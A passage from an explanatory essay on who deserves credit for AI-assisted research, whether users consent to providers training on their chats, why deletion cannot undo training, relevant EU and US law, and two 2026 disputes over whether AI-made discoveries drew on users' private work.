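| 5 | The student rejects this, because the pattern held in two greenhouses | Supplying facts; checking | Student |
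| 6 | The model suggests fungi from the parent plants' soil | Proposing | Model |
| 7 | The student decides to pursue the fungi | Selecting | Student |
| 8 | The student narrows the idea to one family, using the labmate's measurements | Proposing; supplying facts | Student; labmate |
| 9 | The model writes out the hypothesis | Wording | Model |

Someone else might code parts of this differently. Narrowing the fungi to one family could count as selecting, and people can select something with anything from enthusiasm to indifference. *Private Etymology* (Ueno, 2026), which is about the private expressions people develop with AI companions, proposes recording whether a person accepted, only tolerated, rejected or revised a suggested meaning.

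Turning the codes into shares requires a weight for each kind of work. Each contributor gets a portion of that weight based on how often they did that work. For example, the model made three of the four proposals, so it gets three quarters of the weight for proposing. In every row below except the first, the favoured kind of work gets 80% of the total weight and the other five get 4% each.

| What counts most | Student | Model | Labmate |
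|---|---|---|---|
| All six kinds equally | 65% | 29% | 6% |
| Checking | 92% | 7% | 1% |
| Proposing | 35% | 64% | 1% |
| Proposing, leaving out rejected ideas | 55% | 44% | 1% |
| Wording | 16% | 83% | 1% |

The student is the main contributor in three rows and the model in two. Favouring wording is roughly what copyright does, and favouring ideas is closer to patent law, where inventorship depends on who conceived the invention. Counting rejected ideas differently is enough to change the answer. Ruling out explanations is part of science, so the two wrong suggestions may have helped. But a chatbot can produce any number of wrong suggestions, and it would be strange if the model's share grew every time the student had to correct it.

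*I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (Kim, Mindel et al., 2026) used a language model to label 638 real conversations about programming, data analysis, writing and planning, separating the shaping of goals from their execution. People did 75–89% of the shaping, depending on the type of task, and the AI systems did 96–99% of the execution, so who contributed more depends on how one weighs the two. The AI systems contributed more to detailed requirements than to the overall direction.

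How a person writes prompts can also change the shares. In simulations where one model played the user and another the assistant, Kim and colleagues found that the assistant created 31% of the requirements under ordinary conditions and 70% when the simulated user gave only vague hints. A student who describes the greenhouses in detail therefore probably leaves less for the model to decide than one who just asks for ideas.

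People who agree about how someone used AI may still disagree about how much credit that person deserves. The same researchers asked two graduate students to review AI conversations from a class assignment. The reviewers broadly agreed on how the students had used the AI, but one gave a student's work a mark of 0 and the other kept the original 100. Two reviewers are too few to show how common such disagreements are, but the case shows that even a full record may not settle how much credit a student deserves. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026) argues more generally that whether an AI contribution should reduce a person's credit depends on the norms of the setting.

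### Felt ownership and declared authorship

Another approach is to ask users whether the result feels like theirs. Psychologists call this feeling psychological ownership, and *Who Owns the Text?* (2026) distinguishes it from legal authorship. This feeling can also differ from what people say in public.

In *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (Draxler, Werner and colleagues, 2023), 30 people produced postcards from New York in four ways: writing one themselves, editing an AI draft, choosing among three AI texts, and accepting a single AI text unchanged. They then uploaded the postcards to a website with a blank field for the author, and rated how far each text should belong to them or to the AI. On average they thought the AI texts belonged more to the AI, yet only six or seven of the 30 named it as an author for any given method. Editing up to 30 words gave people a greater sense of control than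 receiving a text, but did not measurably increase their sense of ownership.

In a second study, 96 people received finished postcards that the researchers attributed to either an AI or a human ghostwriter called Sasha. This time they picked the authors from a list, and 71 named the AI, while 79 named a human ghostwriter. People credited the AI much more often than in the first study, which suggests that many had left it out there because a blank field didn't prompt them to mention it, although the studies also differed in other ways. Both took place in 2022, when few people had used a chatbot, and a postcard has much lower stakes than a scientific paper. Still, the name someone puts on a text is evidently a poor guide to who they think wrote it.

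*Which Contributions Deserve Credit?* (He, Houde and Weisz, 2025) asked 155 workers at a large technology company to imagine writing something with a partner. The researchers described the partner to some workers as a colleague and to others as an AI system. The workers then chose how to credit various contributions, on a scale from sole authorship for themselves to sole authorship for the partner.

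They generally gave an AI less credit than a colleague for the same work. They would acknowledge a colleague for correcting spelling, but not an AI. For writing half the text, they made a colleague an equal author and an AI a secondary one. But for new ideas they gave both secondary authorship, and the difference between the average scores was not statistically significant. By this standard, the student would be the main author of the hypothesis, and the model would deserve more than a mention for suggesting fungi.

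Respondents disagreed about the principles, though. One thought that whoever supplied the basic idea must be an author, while another would only acknowledge an AI for its ideas. This fits the earlier research reviewed in *Who Shaped What?* (2026), which concludes that people don't judge creative contributions by the amount of activity alone. The survey may also overstate users' contributions, because respondents had to imagine themselves as the writer, which He and colleagues suspect made them claim more credit. Some respondents gave an AI less credit because only a person can take responsibility for a text. That is a sensible reason to put the student's name on the paper, but it doesn't mean the student contributed more.

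### Effort and timing

Experiments since 2025 have tested what makes people feel that AI-assisted work is theirs. *Timing Matters* (2025) asked 60 people to think of arguments about health topics. Half had to come up with at least three ideas before they could use an AI, and the others had it from the start. Those who began alone rated their ownership at 4.99 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.97 for the others, and gave themselves more credit (4.27 against 3.37). Their stronger sense of ownership had some basis, since their ideas overlapped less with the AI's.

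Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Partnering with Generative AI*, had 486 people invent new uses for car parts, randomly assigning them different kinds of AI help or none. Average ownership, again out of seven, was 6.11 without AI, 5.71 with an AI that asked questions, 5.03 with an AI that rewrote a short initial idea, and 4.99 with an ordinary chatbot like the student's. In a second experiment, 640 people invented products for university students, and ownership was also higher with questions than with rewriting or an ordinary chatbot.

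However, when Maier and colleagues read a sample of the conversations, they found no significant link between how deeply people had developed an idea and how strongly they felt it was theirs. The sample was small, so they could have missed a modest link. But if someone in the student's position says the hypothesis feels like their own, that feeling may reflect the chatbot's design more than how much they added.

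Simple design changes can increase users' sense of ownership. In *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership*, Joshi and Vogel (2025) had 29 people write prompts for short stories. Anyone whose prompt was under 150 words had to hold down the send button for up to a minute or move a slider up and down as many as 225 times. Both obstacles led to longer prompts and a greater sense of ownership than an ordinary button did, though everyone used the ordinary button first, so practice may explain part of the difference. In a follow-up with 30 people, AI suggestions for expanding the prompts made them longer still but didn't increase ownership further, which suggests that adding words isn't enough.

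Studies like these are good evidence of how people feel and what they consider fair. This evidence matters for credit, which depends on what a community will recognise, but it can't establish who should control a session record. If feeling like an owner gave someone the right to control the record, a provider could weaken its users' claims by making the send button easier to press. People also don't always care about ownership. *Co-Writing with AI, on Human Terms* (2025) found that whether writers care depends partly on how much time they have and how important the task is. Draxler and colleagues say their own work describes how people declare authorship, not how they should.

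### One prompt and a major result

The student did a lot of checking. Someone could contribute much less by copying an open mathematical problem from a public list, asking an AI to solve it, and getting back a correct proof. Northeastern Global News describes an Erdős problem, one of the many questions the mathematician Paul Erdős left open, as "an extreme version of the attribution dilemma" in everyday work with AI.

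In the invented case, the user did almost none of the six kinds of work and would not be the main contributor under any reasonable weighting of them. Someone else posed the problem, and the user supplied no facts, proposed nothing and had only one answer to choose from. The model worded the proof, and software may have checked it.

It is more useful to ask how different the result would have been with another user than whether it would exist without the user's request. One of the people He and colleagues surveyed claimed some authorship because they had asked for the work, even for an article written mostly by AI. The proof wouldn't exist without the user's request, but it also wouldn't exist without whoever compiled the list, or without electricity. Anyone who pasted in the same problem would probably have received a similar proof. A person without the student's greenhouse results, however,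 might have accepted the explanation about seed size, and would have had no measurements for choosing a family of fungi.

How much a user contributes depends more on the content of their prompts than on the prompts' length or the time spent. A biologist who asks in one line whether fungi from the parent plants' soil could explain the recovery has supplied the central idea, and may have needed years of experience to think of it. Someone else can spend an afternoon sending "try again" and add very little.

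Present norms don't clearly describe the role of the person who pasted in the problem. Respondents in the IBM researchers' survey would, on average, make an AI the primary author of a complete text it wrote on request. But *Nature* and many other publishers don't accept AI systems as authors, because a system can't be accountable for the work. As a reasonable compromise, the user could publish the proof, take responsibility for it, and state plainly that the AI found it. The user would get credit for publishing a correct result but not for discovering it. The user's weak claim doesn't give the provider a stronger one, since its employees may never have heard of the problem either. The provider would have to base its claim on what it spent on the model.

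### Keeping a record of work one didn't do

The person with the one-line prompt has a weak claim to authorship, but could still have good reasons to keep the session. A journal may ask how they got the proof, and other mathematicians may want to know which sources the AI used. If someone later accuses the user of hiding the AI's role, the record could show what they did. The labour argument gives this person little support, but their reliance on the record and their wish for privacy don't depend on how much they contributed to the proof.

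Making custody depend on authorship is also impractical, because nobody can properly judge how much a user contributed without looking at the record. Users therefore shouldn't have to prove their contribution before getting a copy.

Memory is an unreliable guide to how much of the result the user made. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) had 184 people think of solutions to problems such as plastic waste in the ocean, then write a sentence about each one. They did each stage sometimes alone and sometimes with a chatbot. A week later, they had to say where the ideas and sentences had come from. When the AI had helped with the idea and the person had written the sentence alone, the odds of correctly identifying the idea's source were 95% lower than when the person had done both alone. If, hypothetically, people were right 95 times in 100 about unaided work, they would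 be right about 49 times in 100 in this mixed case. Participants also overestimated how accurate they had been.

The student's hypothesis came about in much the same way. The model suggested fungi, and the student developed the idea. A year later, the student could sincerely remember thinking of fungi without help. The record might then count against the student, so the student has good reason to check it before making a public claim.

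Seeing the record can also change how users judge their own part. Kim and colleagues asked ten people to plan a trip with an AI and then showed them an analysis of the conversation. Their ratings of how much of the execution they had done themselves fell by an average of 1.8 points on a five-point scale. The analysis included numerical scores, which may have influenced their ratings, but nine of the ten said it had revealed something they hadn't noticed. A statement saying only that someone used AI would reveal much less. *CreditMap* reports that 250 questions about who had done what could be answered with 94% accuracy from a full log and 0% from a yes-or-no disclosure of AI use.

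All this supports giving users a copy, however little they contributed. But the two users differ in how strongly they can object when someone else uses the session. The user who copied a public problem from a list has little basis for objecting if the provider uses the proof, because the provider could paste the same problem into its own model and probably get a similar proof. That user may still want to keep private the fact that they asked. The provider can't recreate the student's unpublished greenhouse results that way, so control over the results matters to the student even if the model deserves most of the credit for the fungi.

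## Whether users consent to training on their sessions

The student never changed the training setting, so the provider may train on the greenhouse results and everything else in the chat. People who favour provider control count the unchanged setting as permission. But accepting a contract is not quite the same as agreeing to what it allows, and only real agreement would answer the complaint that the provider benefits unfairly from the student's unpublished work.

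### Five conditions

Consent can make an otherwise wrongful act permissible. Cutting someone open is normally an assault, but a surgeon may do it to a patient who has agreed. Because consent has this much force, doctors can't rely on a signature alone. Pistilli and Trevelin (2025) explain in *Can AI be Consentful?* that medical ethics came to require adequate information, the capacity to decide, and a voluntary choice. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also requires a clear affirmative act, agreement to each purpose, and a way to withdraw.

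For an adult deciding about the forty messages, this comes to roughly five conditions:

- Information: the provider tells the student that it trains on chats and what this involves.
- Understanding: the student grasps this well enough to see that it could affect an unpublished hypothesis.
- A real alternative: the student can refuse without losing much.
- Specific scope: the student agrees to training in particular, not to a bundle of loosely related uses.
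- Withdrawal: the student can change their mind, with some effect.

Consent can be good enough without meeting all of these perfectly. Few patients could explain how an anaesthetic works.

### Information and understanding

Providers publish the relevant facts, but where few people would look. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford University study, examined 28 documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, mostly as they stood in May 2025. The researchers coded the documents by hand for what each company collected, kept and trained on. All six companies appeared to train on users' chats by default. For Amazon, this is an inference from a notice in its chatbot, because the company's privacy policy didn't mention AI training.

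The researchers study privacy policies professionally, yet they found it hard to work out the companies' practices. For OpenAI alone, they had to read six documents, including four FAQ pages. Amazon, Meta and OpenAI appeared to keep at least some chats indefinitely. Only Microsoft described removing details such as names and phone numbers before training, although the others may have done so without mentioning it.

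The student is more likely to have seen the switch itself, which OpenAI labels "Improve the model for everyone". King and colleagues think the label plays on users' guilt. That seems a little harsh, since OpenAI does say in the text beneath it that it will train on the user's content. But that text mentions only the benefits, and a reader might not realise that "content" could include an uploaded draft chapter.

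There is less evidence on what users understand. IAPP cites a British study in which 76% of chatbot users lacked a basic understanding of the privacy risks. The student may well know that chatbots "learn from chats" without having connected this with the hypothesis.

### A real alternative

Users' consent depends heavily on how a company asks for it, as Anthropic's 2025 switch to training on consumer chats by default shows. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) gave existing users until 8 October to accept new terms and choose whether to allow training. After that date, they had to choose before they could continue using Claude. Anthropic would keep chats for up to five years if users agreed and for the existing 30 days if they refused. It said the data would help it detect scams and abuse, flag fewer harmless conversations, and improve Claude's skills in areas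 such as coding.

This was better than a silent change, because everybody saw the question and people who refused kept the same service. But the training switch in the pop-up was on by default, so someone who clicked "accept" to get back to work also agreed to training.

The new terms covered only new or resumed chats, but a resumed chat can include messages that users wrote under the old promise. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* says the data the company may train on includes "the entire related conversation". If the student had started a chat in July 2025 and added one line in November, Anthropic could apparently train on the July messages as well.

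The table shows the main settings for personal accounts in 2026. It draws on the providers' help pages, including OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on*.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training before the user acts | On, including for Plus and Pro subscribers | User chooses at sign-up; researchers classify it as on by default | On, while "Keep Activity" is on |
| How to refuse | A switch in the app, or a request through the privacy portal | A switch in the privacy settings | Turn off Keep Activity |
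| What refusing costs | Nothing obvious | Nothing obvious | The saved chat history |
| Refusing for a single chat | Temporary Chat | Incognito chat | Temporary chat |
| What the provider may still use | Conversations with feedback | Conversations with feedback; flagged chats, for safety | Feedback and the last 24 hours of chats; anonymised data |

OpenAI and Anthropic give users a real way to refuse training, if they find the setting. Google's option is much worse for a student working across forty messages. With Keep Activity off, Google holds chats for only 72 hours and uses the last 24 hours as context, so the student couldn't both refuse training and return to the work next week. Google evidently can store data without training on it, because it saves users' audio recordings but doesn't use them to improve its services unless they agree.

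An opt-out also has to stay in effect. In September 2026, users of the forum Hacker News reported that ChatGPT's training switch had turned itself back on, in some cases after an app update or a change of subscription. The AI Downside's *ChatGPT Trains on Your Chats by Default* (2026) notes that others, particularly in the EU, said theirs had stayed off for months or years. OpenAI said that it respects opt-outs and that either of its two ways to opt out is enough, but it didn't explain the reports. These are anecdotes, and nothing suggests that OpenAI turned the switch back on deliberately. Still, a student who opts out would be wise to check it occasionally.

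### Feedback buttons and safety flags

The feedback exception, which lets a thumbs-up override an opt-out, is hard to defend as consent. A student who clicked thumbs-up would probably mean only that the fungi suggestion was good. According to IAPP, at least two providers don't warn users that the click has this effect. A one-line warning beside the button would fix most of the problem. Anthropic does exclude raw files from connected services such as Google Drive, unless someone has copied their contents into the chat.

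If Anthropic's systems flag a conversation for safety reasons, the company may keep it for up to two years and train the models its safety team uses to detect misuse on it, even if the user has opted out of training. The user hasn't consented to this, but a fraudster could defeat any safeguard that required consent by refusing it. It is more honest to justify this exception to the opt-out by the need to prevent harm, and to limit it to that purpose. Anthropic's wording roughly does this by referring to models for its safety team, though an innocent user whose chat is flagged by mistake would still lose the protection of their opt-out.

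### What 300 users said and did

A default that assumes users agree to training would do less harm if most of them would gladly agree. In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, Tran, Lu and colleagues surveyed 300 adult ChatGPT users in the United States. Each person read 30 short scenarios in which an organisation had received their conversations. The researchers randomly varied seven details: the recipient, its location, its purpose, the kind of conversation, what the user had agreed to or known, whether the chats were anonymous, and whether personal details had been removed first. Respondents rated how appropriate and how concerning each scenario was, from 0 to 100.

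Participants gave average ratings of 37.6 for appropriateness and 67.3 for concern. The ratings did not differ detectably by recipient, such as a hospital or a technology company, or by purpose, such as improving the service or training future models. Only the handling of the data affected them, with appropriateness about four points lower when users were not told about the collection than when they were asked first.

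Respondents in Tran and colleagues' study objected to secrecy, but did not clearly prefer being asked to being told. When users had known about the collection but not consented, the score was only 0.37 points lower than when they had consented, a difference that could easily be chance. This finding is narrower than the paper's conclusion that asking people in advance is especially important. The effects were also small. Even a scenario with consent, anonymity and the removal of personal details scored about 41, below the neutral midpoint of 50. The score may be low because the scenarios involved sending chats to an organisation, which people might mind more than training by a provider that already has them.

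Of the same respondents, 82% rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, and on average they doubted that their chats would stay private. Yet 47% had discussed health or wellness with ChatGPT, 35% their finances and 27% their mental health. They were fairly willing (62.9 out of 100) to give a chatbot access to their chat history in return for more personalised answers, but not to their email (16.6).

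People's use of a chatbot shows that they found the service worth the risk. A provider might argue that it also shows they accept training on their messages, but someone who can't easily see a doctor may describe a rash to a chatbot while disliking what the company does with the message. ChatGPT users can also turn training off and keep using the service, so their use of it isn't good evidence that they agree to training. Respondents' willingness to share their chat history is better evidence for the provider, although they were considering a benefit to themselves, not to a general model.

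### Scope, time and autonomy

Pistilli and Trevelin think consent to AI training has deeper problems than badly placed information. They describe three, which they call the scope problem, the temporality problem and the autonomy trap.

The scope problem is that people can't foresee everything a model will do with what it learned from them. A voice actor might agree to record audiobooks, and the resulting model could produce political endorsements in the actor's voice. The student might accept "improving the model" without imagining that this could make a rival's chatbot slightly better at plant biology.

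For consent, it should be enough that the student understands the general kind of use and its main risks. Strictly requiring them to foresee what will be done with their data would rule out too much. A scientist who publishes a paper can't foresee what readers will do with it, but we still consider the publication voluntary. "Training our chatbot" could meet the standard, but "developing new products and services" is probably too vague.

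The temporality problem is that users consent at one moment, while a model can keep the effects of their data, change through further training, and produce text that later models learn from. Pistilli and Trevelin call the weakening link between the original agreement and later uses "consent decay". For the student's hypothesis, however, the risk falls over time, since training hardly matters once the student has published.

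The autonomy trap is that a free choice now can leave a person less free later. Pistilli and Trevelin give the example of people who share financial data and later find that a lending algorithm has classified them as risky. Another example would be a plant breeder whose chats help to automate plant breeding. This seems the weakest of the three objections to training. Many valid choices, such as taking a mortgage, limit later ones, and what usually matters is whether the person could foresee the limit, which is the scope problem again. The lending example also involves a company judging an identifiable customer, so it applies better to memory entries than to training on de-identified chats.

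### Asking for permission in more detail

In *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in*, Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues (2026) propose replacing the single yes-or-no choice about training on music and other creative work. They point out that a musician who agrees to training accepts every later use of the model, while one who refuses misses out on uses they might welcome. They propose also checking permission when someone uses the model. A musician could allow educational uses but not advertising, for example, and an AI agent would compare each request with those conditions before the model produced anything.

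This could work for a named singer, but it would not work well for the student. A rival could ask why some seedlings recover faster without mentioning the student, and the checking agent would have no reason to connect that question to the student.

Conditions on training itself would suit the student better. Christakis proposes a "Sealed Mode" for health conversations, with no training, no advertising, short storage and very limited human access. Unlike a temporary chat, it could still remember what the user needs it to. A provider could offer something similar for unpublished research, with an end date. The student could then agree to training after publication, which the current switch doesn't allow.

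### Why deletion does not undo training

Suppose the student realises all this a year later and deletes the chat. If the provider has already trained on it, deletion comes too late for that model, for reasons that go back to how training works:

1. The provider copies the chat from its ordinary storage into a set of training examples.
2. A program runs the model on a batch of examples, measures the model's errors, and works out how to adjust each parameter to make them smaller. It averages these adjustments over the whole batch.
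3. The next batch starts from the adjusted parameters, so everything the model learns afterwards depends slightly on the student's chat.
4. The finished model works without the training examples, and the provider can release it.
5. When the student deletes the chat, the provider erases a stored text. The parameters stay as they were.

The provider can't remove the student's contribution by simply subtracting it, because the student's chat also changes the effect of later training examples. Suppose a model has one parameter, which starts at 10, and each example moves it a tenth of the way towards some target. The student's chat has a target of 20, so it moves the parameter from 10 to 11. A stranger's chat then has a target of 0, and moves it from 11 to 9.9. Subtracting the 1 that the student added gives 8.9, but without the student's chat, the stranger's would have moved the parameter from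 10 to 9. This error is easy to correct by hand with one parameter and two steps, but much harder to correct in a large model, which has billions of parameters and goes through a very long series of steps.

The sure way to remove a chat's influence is to retrain the model without it, which is far too expensive for each request. Machine unlearning is the search for cheaper methods. One method, SISA, which Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues published in 2021, divides the training data into separate parts, trains a model on each and combines their answers. With 20 equal parts, removing the student's chat means retraining one of the 20 models, starting from a point saved before it was trained on the chat. This removes the chat completely, but each model learns from much less data, and providers don't normally build their leading chatbots this way. King and colleagues mention a related design from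 the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, in which data owners can decide when their data is active in the model.

Other methods adjust a finished model until it stops producing the unwanted material, which takes less computing but is less reliable. Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues tested several in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024). On average, their models kept 21% of the knowledge they should have lost. After the researchers compressed the models by storing each parameter less precisely, a common way to save memory, they retained 83%. Much of the knowledge had evidently stayed in the parameters. Newer methods may do better, but Anthropic still tells users that their data will remain in models it has already trained.

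Unlearning is also hard to define for an idea. A provider could try to remove the student's exact wording from its model, but it couldn't sensibly remove the idea that soil fungi might help seedlings, since an earlier version of the model suggested this before being trained on the chat.

Withdrawing consent affects only future training. Similarly, someone who leaves a medical trial can't normally have their results removed from a published paper. Providers often replace their models, though, and a new model trained from scratch can leave out deleted chats. The French privacy regulator recommends periodic retraining for this purpose where proportionate. This would be adequate for most users if providers explained it before training, but it doesn't help a student whose hypothesis is sensitive for only one year, because the new model may come too late.

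### European law

The GDPR applies to personal data, which European courts interpret broadly. In *Nowak* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that a candidate's written exam answers were personal data. The student's messages probably are too, at least while the provider can link them to the account. Once the provider has truly anonymised them, the GDPR no longer applies, even if they still contain the hypothesis word for word.

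A company that relies on consent under the GDPR can't turn training on by default, because the court ruled in *Planet49* (2019) that a pre-ticked box isn't valid consent. But consent is only one of several lawful grounds. For European users, Google relies on "legitimate interests" to improve its models with their chats, and on consent for audio recordings and some features such as memory. In King and colleagues' study, every company that mentioned the GDPR claimed legitimate interests. Training on the student's sessions may therefore be legal even though the student never consented.

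To rely on legitimate interests, a company must have a lawful interest, show that the processing is necessary for it, and check that the user's interests don't outweigh its own. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, accepted that AI developers could in principle pass this test, depending on the facts. In May 2025 a court in Cologne refused to stop Meta from training on public posts by adults. Training on private chats is harder to justify, because people don't expect others to read them and volunteers might supply enough examples. Training on health data is harder still, because under the GDPR legitimate interests alone aren't enough to allow its use.

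Users have a right to object to processing that relies on this ground. They must give reasons relating to their own situation, and the company must then stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue. Protecting an unpublished hypothesis seems a good reason. In practice, the opt-out switch is easier to use because it requires no reason.

### American law and the human-review lawsuit

The United States has no general federal privacy law, so users' protection depends largely on whether companies keep their promises. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive practices. In 2004 it brought a case against Gateway Learning, which had promised not to share customers' information, then changed its policy and rented out data it had already collected. In February 2024 the FTC warned AI companies that quietly changing their terms to allow training on user data could also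 break the law. Anthropic announced its 2025 change openly and excluded old chats that users did not resume. Its use of resumed chats is more doubtful, because they include messages written under the earlier terms.

According to King and colleagues, the FTC has forced three companies to delete algorithms along with the data used to build them, but none was a large chatbot developer. Such an order removes what a model learned from someone's data by destroying the whole model, and no regulator is likely to do that to a leading chatbot over one student's chat.

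Courts may soon consider how clearly a provider must disclose what it does. In September 2026, 404 Media reported that OpenAI was paying hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the replies, under the codename Project Lily (summarised in Constantin, 2026, *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*). The contractors don't see usernames, but they can see a summary of the user's memories, which sometimes shows roughly where the person lives. A contractor who rated the fungi answer could therefore learn what else the student works on.

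Two users then filed a proposed class action. According to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*, they allege that OpenAI misled people about their privacy, because "strangers" at outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent. The court does not appear to have ruled on the claim yet.

OpenAI has said publicly that a filter removes personal information before anyone reads a chat, though it acknowledges in its documentation that the filter can miss things. When 404 Media asked where it had told users about human readers, OpenAI at first didn't reply, then pointed to a help page. It has a reasonable point, because King and colleagues found human review described in OpenAI's documents in 2025. If the case depends on deception, the main question may be whether a statement on a help page is enough when the product feels like a private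 conversation. Google's warning to Gemini users would be much easier to defend.

A separate suit, filed in October, concerns whether minors can consent. The family of two children in Hawaii, aged 12 and 16, argues that ChatGPT's terms are void for minors under California law and that OpenAI therefore had no valid permission to train on their chats. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Sued in Class Action Over Children's ChatGPT Data* (2026) reports the allegation that a child could open an account by giving a name, claiming to be at least 13 and clicking "Continue". No court has ruled on the family's claim either. OpenAI now lets parents manage the training setting on a linked teenager's account.

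### The case for leaving training on by default

Defenders of the default can make a good case without claiming that silence is consent. Some default has to apply to people who never open the settings. Training improves a service that everyone uses, one person's chats add very little risk, and anyone who objects can refuse in under a minute. People who volunteer their chats may also be unrepresentative, and Microsoft says more diverse conversations help its chatbot with regional languages and cultural references. Tran and colleagues' results also give some support, since respondents seemed to care more about being told about training than about being asked for permission.

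The default can decide for many users who never look at the setting. Imagine 100 users, of whom 10 object strongly enough to find the switch, 10 would volunteer, and 80 never look. The provider gets 90 people's chats if training is on by default and 10 people's if it is off. The users' opinions are the same in both cases, so we can't infer what the other 80 want from whether the provider has their chats. Providers generally leave training off for businesses, which have lawyers to read the terms, and this makes it harder to believe that an informed customer would obviously accept the deal.

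Instead of choosing either default, a provider could ask every user directly, with neither answer selected in advance. Anthropic has already shown that a company can make all its users answer a question before they continue. Many users would probably say yes, and the provider could seek more volunteers from underrepresented groups.

Until providers ask users directly, it would be more accurate to say that they train on most people's chats without consent, and to defend the practice on other grounds. Those grounds may be strong enough for a request to rewrite an email, where the user has little to lose. They are weaker for a student who shares a new hypothesis, because the student could lose credit for having it first and can't remove the chat from a trained model. A direct question would also give the student a reason to think about the hypothesis before sending it.

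## Whether an idea can be traced through a provider's systems

Suppose the student leaves the training setting on, and a year later a rival laboratory publishes the soil fungi hypothesis. The student would want to know whether the rival got the idea through the provider. Two groups of researchers faced a similar question in September 2026, and in both cases the rival was the provider itself.

### The Navier–Stokes dispute

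The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about ninety years, mathematicians didn't know whether a flow that starts out smooth can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. The question was one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each worth a million dollars.

Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had spent about a year on closely related problems as a private collaboration. They used Claude and OpenAI's programming assistant, Codex, and put all their drafts into Codex. On 15 August they proved that a fluid without viscosity (internal friction) can break down in this way when a smooth outside force pushes it.

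*On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives OpenAI's side. On 1 September its researchers heard rumours that someone had solved two Millennium Prize problems, so they set an unreleased model to work on all the open ones. The model ran as many agents at once, and these could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. When some of them solved an easier problem about fluids without viscosity, OpenAI moved more agents to Navier–Stokes and gave them that proof to build on. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents. On 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started, it had a proof that a fluid with viscosity can also break down under a smooth outside force, which settles the prize problem.

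OpenAI contacted Buckmaster the next day. By his account, its researchers first told him they had given the model only the problem statement, and he learned during the calls that a team had guided it through easier problems. When he asked whether the model had seen the Codex sessions or trained on them, they said it did not look up user data. He then asked again about training. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes him: "I did not get an answer".

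The pair published their results about twelve hours before OpenAI announced its proof on 8 September, according to Quanta Magazine. Buckmaster said he was accusing nobody and did not know whether OpenAI had used their data. OpenAI said neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work before its release, and nobody had accessed their specific data to solve the problem. It could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, but thought this unlikely.

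Three days later an OpenAI spokesperson went further, telling the Australian broadcaster ABC that Buckmaster's Codex prompts "over the last two months" could not have influenced the system "in any way, including training". A user of a social network for mathematicians, theHigherGeometer (2026), quoted the statement and asked why the denial covered only two months and how OpenAI could now be certain.

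The denial covers the two months back to about 11 July. That includes the August breakthrough, the most valuable thing in the sessions, but not the earlier drafts from most of a year's work. The denial also doesn't mention Alpöge's prompts. OpenAI could have an innocent reason for the two-month limit. If it had stopped collecting user data for this model before July, it could rule out later prompts without checking any of them. The quoted statement didn't give a reason.

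The two teams proved different things:

| | Buckmaster and Alpöge | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid without viscosity | Breakdown with a smooth outside force | Breakdown with no outside force |
| Fluid with viscosity | A result for a weakened form of viscosity, which they had not finished checking | Breakdown with a smooth outside force |

Sam Altman wrote that the approaches "appear to be different", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*. Live Science reports that Buckmaster disputes this. The outside force alarmed him because he knew of almost nobody else who was attacking the prize problem that way, and he doubted that a model would choose that approach within days from the problem statement alone.

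But the official problem statement includes versions with an outside force, and OpenAI says it gave each version to separate groups of agents. Quanta Magazine points out that both teams also relied heavily on a strategy Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had already developed. A shared published source would explain why the teams took similar approaches even if OpenAI's model had learned nothing from the drafts, though the drafts could also have helped. Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem*, found no evidence proving that the model was trained on the pair's private work.

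### The enzyme dispute

Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (23 September 2026) announced a discovery that Claude had made "with only high-level direction from our scientists". About 950 agents searched DNA data for 21 hours. They noticed an unusual pattern of repeated DNA next to a known type of enzyme in viruses that infect bacteria, but nobody knew what this system did. Biologists also first noticed CRISPR, now the basis of gene editing, as a pattern of repeats.

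The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that the new finding matched its work. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) adds that the team had studied the enzymes for four years without publishing its findings, and regularly used Anthropic's models to write code and draft manuscripts. Mestre said the team had known about the repeats for more than a year. He was concerned that Anthropic had trained later models on what the team shared.

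Anthropic replied with three statements that differ in scope. It said it was not aware of any previously published work describing the system, which doesn't contradict Mestre, since his team hadn't published. It said its molecular biology team had no access to users' transcripts, a statement that doesn't cover anyone else at the company. Finally, it said Claude "was also not trained on any user transcripts", which, read literally, covers every user and every version of Claude.

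That last statement is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's consumer terms, which let it train on the chats of personal users who leave the setting on. Anthropic may not have used this permission for the model in question, or it may have meant only raw transcripts and not training examples made from them. Mestre's account type and the dates of his chats also matter, because Anthropic leaves out business accounts by default and included consumer chats only from autumn 2025. The denial would have been more useful if it had specified the model, the kinds of data and the period.

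Mestre called the result "essentially the same finding" but did not allege deliberate copying, according to Hunt (2026) in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. He thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

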